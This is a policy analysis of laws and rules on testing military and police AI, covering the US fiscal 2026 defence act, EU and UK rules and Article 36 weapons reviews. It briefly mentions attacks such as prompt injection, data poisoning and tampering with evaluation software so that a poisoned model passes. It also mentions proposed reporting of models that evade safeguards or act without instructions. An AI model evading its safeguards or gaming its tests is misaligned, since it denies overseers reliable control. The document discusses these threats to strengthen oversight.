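Every year Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act, which sets policy for the Pentagon. The act for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. It contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI, many of them meant to speed up its adoption, according to *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026).

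Section 1533 comes closest to a general duty to test. According to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, the Pentagon had until 1 June 2026 to set up a team under its chief AI officer. The team has until 1 June 2027 to write a standard assessment framework, including performance standards, test procedures and security requirements. The Pentagon must then use the framework to assess all its major AI systems by 1 January 2028.

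A system counts as major only if it has at least 500 Pentagon users a year, supports military operations or other Pentagon work, and affects an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. GenAI.mil easily meets the first condition, but a targeting tool with 60 users would not count as major, regardless of what it targets. The definition also excludes systems still in research or testing. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users, and want Congress to ask how the Pentagon will assess them.

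The act does not set a pass mark either, which is defensible because an error rate written into law could soon be out of date and hard to change. But it also does not specify what happens to a system that performs badly. The Pentagon could find that a detector misses half the tanks, keep using it, and still comply with section 1533. Congress also did not ask for a list of prohibited or high-risk uses, which the Biden administration's 2024 framework for national security AI had included, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025).

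The act allows much more time for assessing models than the January 2026 strategy's 30-day rule allows for deploying new frontier models. A model released on the day the act became law could have reached Pentagon staff by mid-January 2026 and stayed in use for almost two years before anyone had to assess it. Its supplier would probably have replaced it several times by then.

AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Pentagon 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to put in place a security policy for all its AI. The policy has to cover prompt injection, tampering, model theft and malicious code hidden in model files. It must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. A separate review, due to Congress by 31 August 2026, had to cover how well existing practices work, including the risks from AI tools that staff use without permission.

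Section 1513 extends security duties to contractors. The Pentagon must write a framework covering dangers such as data poisoning and insider threats, then change its procurement rules so that companies have to follow it. The requirements are stricter for systems whose theft or corruption would do more harm. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the framework also protects the software that evaluates a model's trustworthiness. This is sensible because an intruder who altered the test could make a poisoned model pass it.

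The act also requires the Pentagon to weigh these benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. Basumallik and colleagues expect the Pentagon under Hegseth to favour speed, and think Congress may have to press for a proper comparison. The framework and the contractor rules may take a long time, because section 1513 sets no deadline for either, as the law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *CMMC for AI?*. The Pentagon's existing security certification for contractors, CMMC, began with a similar provision in the fiscal 2020 act and took years to finish. Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to build on such schemes where it can. In July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the second phase of CMMC while it looked for ways to make compliance easier, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*.

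### Did the Pentagon meet its deadlines?

By December 2026 four of these dates had passed: 1 June for the assessment team, 16 June for the security policy and for a progress report on the contractor rules, and 31 August for the security review. There seems to be no public confirmation that the Pentagon met any of them. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Binders won’t stop bullets* noted that the mid-June date for the progress report had passed, but did not say whether Congress had received anything.

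This is weak evidence of failure, because the act requires the Pentagon to inform committees of Congress, not the public. But the committees may not hear much either. Section 1533 requires a briefing within 30 days after the Pentagon completes each step, and does not clearly require one if the Pentagon never completes the step.

A Pentagon instruction in force since 8 September requires developers to review and security-test code written by AI as rigorously as code written by people, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A person must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, and teams must record which models and versions they used. The instruction also refers to a Pentagon guide on AI security risks, so some of the material that section 1512 calls for evidently exists. These rules for AI-written code would not help with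 a vehicle detector that has learned the wrong thing from its training photographs.

The act also requires intelligence agencies to have standards for testing the performance, safety, fairness and other qualities of publicly available models they use in classified work. Toh (2025), a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, calls this framework "threadbare" in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*. Earlier guidance from the Biden White House went further by providing for independent reviewers. But it also let agencies waive its safeguards very freely, so it may have been weaker than it looked.

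### Two bills in Congress

The House of Representatives passed its version of the fiscal 2027 defence bill on 22 July 2026, by 219 votes to 206. The bill would create a programme to record, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon, from development to operational use, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The House Armed Services Committee's version also included a framework for getting AI models onto Pentagon platforms faster, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*.

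Such a programme could alert the owner of one drone fleet to a fault that another unit had already found. It would be less useful for measuring reliability unless units also recorded how often they used each system.

In July, Senate Democrats blocked debate on their chamber's version of the bill, partly over the war in Iran. After the November elections, in which Democrats won both chambers for the next Congress, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain. By early December, however, leaders of the two chambers were close to releasing an agreed text, although both chambers still had to vote on it, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. It is unclear whether the incident programme survived the negotiations.

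In October, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a separate bill on companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. These companies would have to report who has access to their models' parameters, and any known cases of a model evading its safeguards or acting without instructions (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). They would have to certify every 90 days that this information was still accurate, and report any national security incident, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours.

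A company would have seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model, counted from when it discovers that the problem is material. It could therefore spend two months deciding whether a problem matters, report it after 67 days and claim to be on time. The bill is mainly about disclosure, so a company that had never looked for weaknesses would have none to report. It would also miss small suppliers, since a firm with a $4 million contract for a drone's detector falls far below the threshold. The senators will have to reintroduce the bill unless Congress passes it or adds it to another law before its term ends in early January 2027.

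### Europe's military exclusion

The EU AI Act of 2024 does not apply to AI sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. So if an army lends its reconnaissance drone to the police to look for a burglar, the detector on board comes within the act and must comply with it. A domestic intelligence service that searches for a face on national security grounds stays outside the act, even if it uses the same software as the police.

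The EU's AI Act classes much police AI as high-risk, including face searches of stored pictures and tools that assess the reliability of evidence. The supplier must test such a system before selling it, against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen beforehand to suit its purpose. It must also design the system to resist data poisoning and evasion attacks. The act is unusual in covering both accidental errors and deliberate attacks. But the supplier chooses the thresholds, at least until European standards bodies agree on common ones.

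For most police tools, the supplier certifies its own work. Face recognition systems need an assessment by an outside body if no agreed European standard exists or the supplier has not fully followed it. For police use, that body is normally the country's data protection regulator. A supplier that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides to what extent its own police can be fined.

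These duties were to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027. The act as passed in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring older systems into line, unless the design changed significantly. A police force could therefore keep using its existing software for years before the tests become compulsory. The act's limits on live face recognition took effect in February 2025. Police may use it in public places only for listed purposes, such as finding a kidnap victim or preventing a terrorist attack, and normally need permission from a judge or an independent authority first.

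In an emergency, police may start using a high-risk system before it has passed its assessment, provided they apply for permission without undue delay. If the regulator refuses, they must stop using the system and discard its results. This exemption is better designed than most because police lose what they gained by skipping the assessment, although discarding the results would do little to help someone they had already arrested.

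### The Bridges judgment and the planned UK law

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, took South Wales Police to court after it used live facial recognition cameras near him while he was shopping in December 2017 and at a protest in March 2018. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had acted unlawfully because its policies gave officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras, and because its assessment of the privacy risks was inadequate.

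The court also found a breach of the equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their decisions affect different groups. South Wales Police had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The supplier had kept details of its training data confidential. The judges could understand the commercial reason for this, but held that it did not release the police from their duty. They also held that having an officer check each match before acting on it was not enough to meet the duty.

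Although nobody had proved that the software was biased, the force lost because it had not tried to find out. The judgment is therefore one of the clearest legal statements of the case for testing software before relying on it. The force and London's Metropolitan Police later commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test the NEC software they use.

The judgment requires reasonable steps but doesn't set a particular error rate. It concerns bias, so a force could comply without learning whether a criminal can fool the cameras. Enforcement depends on someone like Bridges going to court, and he won a declaration that the police had acted unlawfully but no damages. A force can also rely on a good test report for a product other than the one it uses, as Essex Police did when it cited the NEC results.

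The UK government now plans a more specific law. Police would have to show evidence from independent tests that their face recognition does not discriminate by age, gender or race, and a new regulator could pause its use, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. Pausing use would be much faster than a lawsuit. Members of the public consulted by the government also wanted regular audits and special training in handling misidentifications.

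The announcement does not specify what the tests must measure. Whether Corsight's software counted as fair depended partly on the length of the watchlist, so a certificate that only called software unbiased would mean little. The law, or its planned code of practice, should require evidence for the software version, threshold and watchlist length that a force actually uses. It would also need to cover masks and spoofed faces if Parliament wants police to know about attacks as well as bias.

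### What the UK defence ministry requires

The UK has no statute on testing military AI. The Ministry of Defence relies mainly on an internal rulebook, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which it published in November 2024 as Joint Service Publication 936. It covers AI from the first plans to withdrawal from service. Project teams must plan how they will check that a system works, consider attacks on its data and model, and reassess the system when it or its use changes. Each major part of the ministry appoints a senior officer who is accountable for responsible AI.

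This policy is wider than the American act in one respect, because it has no minimum number of users. It covers both a targeting tool for 60 analysts and an assistant for the entire ministry. But the team that wants the system does much of the checking, and the policy sets no common error rate. The ministry can also change the policy without a vote in Parliament. Only the contract binds a supplier, so the ministry has to include any duty to allow tests or repair failures in it.

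### Does Article 36 imply testing?

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of people in war, binds more than 170 states. Its Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether using it would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not joined the treaty, but Pentagon policy has required legal reviews of weapons since the 1970s.

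The article does not mention tests, and a lawyer may need hardly any to review a rifle that fires a known type of bullet, since it raises few new questions. AI is harder to review on paper. The same treaty forbids weapons that an army cannot direct at a specific military target, so the reviewer of a drone that picks its own targets needs trials to find out how often it mistakes an ambulance for an army lorry. The Red Cross's 2006 guide to these reviews lists the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism among the things to consider.

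Article 36 can reasonably be read as requiring test evidence for such weapons, because a state cannot determine whether a weapon is lawful without knowing how it behaves. But a state could rely on the supplier's figures, and the treaty does not set an acceptable error rate or number of trials, or require publication. It also leaves open whether a retrained model is a new weapon. The Red Cross guide recommends that states review weapons again after changes to how they work, which could mean monthly reviews for a model that changes every month.

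Software that only suggests targets is another difficult case. Article 36 covers any "means or method of warfare", and lawyers disagree about whether that includes platforms such as Maven. A state that decides it doesn't can leave them out of the review, even if officers accept nearly everything the software suggests.

Reviewers also need time. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that in September 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to complete legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information. Ten days may be enough if that information already includes good trials, but it is too short to hold new ones in a different season. The memo also allows interim approvals where tests point to low or manageable risk, so even these require some testing.

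### Waivers, secrecy and missing penalties

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons requires realistic tests, and senior officials must approve a weapon before development and again before use. The deputy defense secretary can waive those approvals for an "urgent military need". Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act now requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of a waiver, giving the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. Toh calls this a "small but critical step", though it does not limit the number of waivers, and the weapon could already have been in combat for a month when the notice arrives.

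The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive, which would make waivers unnecessary. The June 2026 presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI*. An earlier act requires the Pentagon to brief Congress on any change, but Congress would have to pass a law to reverse one. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board cannot waive tests that a statute requires. But section 1533 lets the Pentagon set the test procedures, so the board could perhaps waive a procedure as long as some assessment still took place.

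Notices under section 1061 must be unclassified, although the Pentagon can add a classified annex. Most other duties give outsiders less to check. States seldom publish their Article 36 reviews, and European police will register their high-risk systems in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see. A regulator or committee with access can partly make up for this secrecy if it has people who can understand a test report.

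Some of the bodies responsible for this work are short of staff. Section 1533 gives a large task to the Pentagon's AI office, whose responsible AI division had filled only three of its ten posts as of February. The act also created a committee of senior officials to plan for more advanced AI, but gave it no staff or budget of its own and requires it to meet only once every three months. By the end of June, almost three months after its deadline, Basumallik and colleagues could find no public sign that the committee existed. However, Section 1507 bars the Pentagon from eliminating certain red teams that support operational tests unless it first gives Congress a specified certification, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

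Sections 1512, 1513 and 1533 include no penalty for delay, although Congress has used such penalties elsewhere. Section 1509 of the same act withholds some of the money for a programme to connect the armed forces' command systems until the Pentagon delivers an investment plan. The Senate's version of the fiscal 2027 bill restricts some officials' travel until they meet set objectives, according to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026). Congress could give the 2028 assessments more force by withholding money from any major system that has not been assessed, with an exception for systems that troops already depend on in combat.
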